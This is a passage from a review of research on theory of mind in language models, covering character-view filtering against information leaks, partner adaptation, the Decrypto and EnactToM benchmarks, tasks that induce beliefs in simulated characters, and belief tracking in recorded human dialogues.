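The most reliable remedy was to withhold the hidden fact from the model. Zhang used a program to build a *character view* from the record of who could perceive what. This view keeps the events the character could perceive and replaces each other event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across the 11 models, the character view reduced the average leak from 60.7 points to zero.

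The zero is unsurprising, because a model can't repeat a fact it never received. The more informative result is that characters still used the facts they were allowed to know, slightly more often than before (by 0.6 points). Replacing an event worked better than deleting it. After deletion, characters played by four of the models mentioned the part they could have observed in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view.

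Models were less reliable when they did the filtering themselves, as in SimToM. In the first study, asking a model to list what the character could perceive before answering reduced the leak by 65% on average. This worked well for models that wrote accurate lists, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists when the speech was in a language the character didn't know. The next table compares methods on six models in the second study. Each cell gives the leak in points, then the percentage of replies that used the content when the character had access to it.

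| Hidden content | Full scene | Full scene with a written rule | Model filters the scene | Character view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unheard speech | 57.2 / 89.7 | 34.4 / 93.4 | 47.7 / 93.5 | 0.1 / 89.0 |
| Unknown language | 31.0 / 91.5 | 32.3 / 95.6 | 2.0 / 62.9 | −0.1 / 87.8 |
| Unseen action | 45.7 / 79.3 | 27.2 / 96.6 | 22.2 / 81.5 | −0.1 / 80.5 |
| Private message | 56.8 / 94.2 | 31.3 / 96.8 | 4.8 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 90.9 |

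The models' own filters often left in speech the character had not heard, and in other cases they removed too much. Qwen3.8-27B reduced one event to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese, and its use of permitted foreign-language speech fell from 86% to 0%.

Filtering with a program works here because the record of access is correct and the character has no way to infer the hidden fact. The scenes are also short, and each has one hidden fact.

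### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they test only *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. They want tests of *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a partner. They say we take for granted that a person who can predict a partner will use the prediction, but we can't assume this of a language model. GPT-4o's inconsistent predictions and explanations in Muchovej and colleagues' experiment give this concern some support.

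Their main example is Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who makes the same move for 100 rounds. They measure adaptation by *regret*, the reward a player misses by not making the best moves:

regret = the sum over all rounds of (best possible reward − actual reward).

A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Paper earns 1 every round against an opponent who always plays Rock, while mixing the three moves evenly earns 0 on average, a regret of 1 per round. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round. Playing the best response to its own predictions would have reduced its regret to about 0.05.

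This failure is striking, but it may not generalize to newer models or other prompts. The experiment tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral, which are now very old. The researchers also used separate prompts for the predictions and the moves, so the prompt for a move did not include the model's prediction. A prompt that asked for both might have closed much of the gap, as the reminder did for behaviour predictions in SimpleToM.

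It is also doubtful that adapting to such an opponent requires theory of mind. A simple program that learned from past moves and rewards, without representing anyone's beliefs, had a regret of only 0.083. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the ability by the problem it solves and not by how it solves it. Their measure can therefore show that a model fails to adapt, but a good score doesn't show that the model reasons about what the other player knows.

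The comparison with people is also too favourable. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a theory that people have a fast, automatic way of tracking other minds and a slow, effortful one. On this view, people reason explicitly about mental states less often because it takes effort, so they too may fail to use what they could work out about a partner if somebody asked.

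### Choosing hints that an opponent will not understand

Decrypto is a word game in which a player must consider what two others know. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts it for language models. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, for example "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane", numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code such as 2-3-4 and gives a public hint for each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob must use the keywords to work out the code. Eve, who doesn't know the keywords, tries to guess the code from the hints and revealed codes of earlier turns. Eve wins if she guesses correctly twice or Bob gets the code wrong twice.

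After Alice had given her hints, the researchers asked the model playing her to predict Eve's guess. Eve found the code on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted on nearly every turn that she would find it. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only guess among 24 codes, with about a 4% chance of being right. Emphasising in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made little difference. The predictions also conflict with the models' own play, because Alice should choose different hints if she expects Eve to understand them.

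The researchers also adapted the Smarties task. A model playing Eve guessed the keywords, then learned the real ones in a separate prompt and had to say what Eve had originally thought they were. Most models correctly gave an answer that differed from the real keywords. None reproduced its original guess more than 10% of the time, but this was a demanding test of consistency because the model could not see that guess and had to come up with the same four words again. Failing it is therefore weak evidence that a model has trouble with false beliefs.

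People were better partners than the models. In ten games with human hints, the original human decoders misunderstood 11 codes and won 40%. When the games were replayed with models in Bob's place, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 12.7 misunderstandings and won 17%. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

### Working with partners who have different information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks in a simulated household. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only its partner can reach that cabinet. The team succeeds if the objects end up in the right places. Afterwards the agents answer questions about what their partners know, and these answers get a separate score.

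The researchers built a standard set of tasks and a hard set. They gave the program that wrote the hard set more examples of tasks that current models had failed. The table shows average success over three attempts for four of the seven models and for all seven together.

| Model | Standard, tasks | Standard, questions | Hard, tasks | Hard, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
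| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Average of all seven | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task on all three attempts. But with a 5% success rate and independent attempts, a model would succeed all three times on only about one task in 8,000. The percentages imply that each model attempted about 40 tasks per set, so a score of zero was almost inevitable and adds little information beyond the average success rates.

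The averages only partly support the paper's conclusion that models can state what partners know but can't act on it. The hard set fits that conclusion, but on the standard set the seven models did equally well on average at acting and answering, and both Gemini models were better at acting. The questions also appear to have been easier on the hard set, since scores on them were more than double those on the standard set, so the gap there reflects both harder tasks and easier questions.

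The researchers read 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object in the wrong one. The researchers had also checked that agents could complete every task when they shared all the information, which rules out many purely physical obstacles. But sharing everything removes the need to plan and ration messages. *ToMAS* (2026) warns that some coordination failures in teams of AI agents come from communication rules, tools or system design and have nothing to do with a partner's knowledge.

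### Bringing about a belief through action

A Sally-Anne story can also be a task in which the model must make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, rather than say what she believes. The model could let her see the marble in the basket, send her out of the room and then move it to the box.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models 600 tasks of this kind in settings such as a hotel and a hospital. The models could move objects and direct characters into or out of rooms, but could not talk anyone into a belief. The goals included true and false beliefs, some of them about what another character believed. Each task had a matching set of questions about a story in which the same beliefs came about, and a model had to answer all of them correctly. The table gives percentages for the 440 tasks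 with false beliefs.

| Model | Brought about the beliefs | Answered the questions | Brought about the beliefs but failed the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 80.9 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 80.7 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 84.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 76.8 | 16.8 |

Three of these models were much better at answering than at acting, as Riemer and colleagues would expect. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It also brought about the right beliefs in 73% of the tasks whose questions it failed, so a wrong answer did little to predict whether it could act. One possible reason is that a model can choose its own simple plan when it acts, but has to follow a given story to answer the questions. Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may have benefited from training to act as an agent.

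Forty people also took part, each completing 15 tasks with a click-and-drag interface. Only GPT-5 clearly outperformed them, though its success varied more between settings. The comparison is approximate because the people and the models used different interfaces. The researchers also included only people who had passed two simple versions of the task. The simulated characters always went where the model sent them, which real people would not do. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

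### What real partners know during a task

The writer of a story or simulation decides what each character has perceived, but nobody keeps a record of what each person perceives in a real conversation. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) used recordings of people working in pairs. A searcher walked through a building looking for coloured boxes, while a director elsewhere gave instructions by voice from an incomplete map. The searcher wore a camera, so the researchers could check where the searcher was and what was in view.

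Two people used the video to write down the searcher's and director's beliefs, goals and commitments after each of 1,142 remarks, and their notes were the reference. Two people without the video and three language models did the same from the dialogue alone. A language model counted the differences between these notes and the reference.

| Who tracked the beliefs | All differences | Beliefs without support in the reference |
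|---|---|---|
| People without the video | about 1,600 | 233 |
| o3-mini | about 1,250 | 645 |
| Gemma | about 1,250 | 446 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 3,400 | 1,510 |

People without the video invented far fewer beliefs than the models did, but they differed from the reference more often overall than two of the models. These totals can't establish who did best, because each model judged its own work and Claude judged the people's. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, 52% of the differences Claude had found in the people's work were real, compared with 88% of those o3-mini had found in its own.

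The study is more useful for showing what a transcript leaves out. If the searcher sees a pink box and doesn't mention it, neither a person nor a model can learn this from the dialogue. Such omissions count as differences from the reference even when the reader reasoned correctly. They also limit the use of Zhang's remedy outside games, because a program can't accurately track what the searcher knows from a conversation that never mentions the box.
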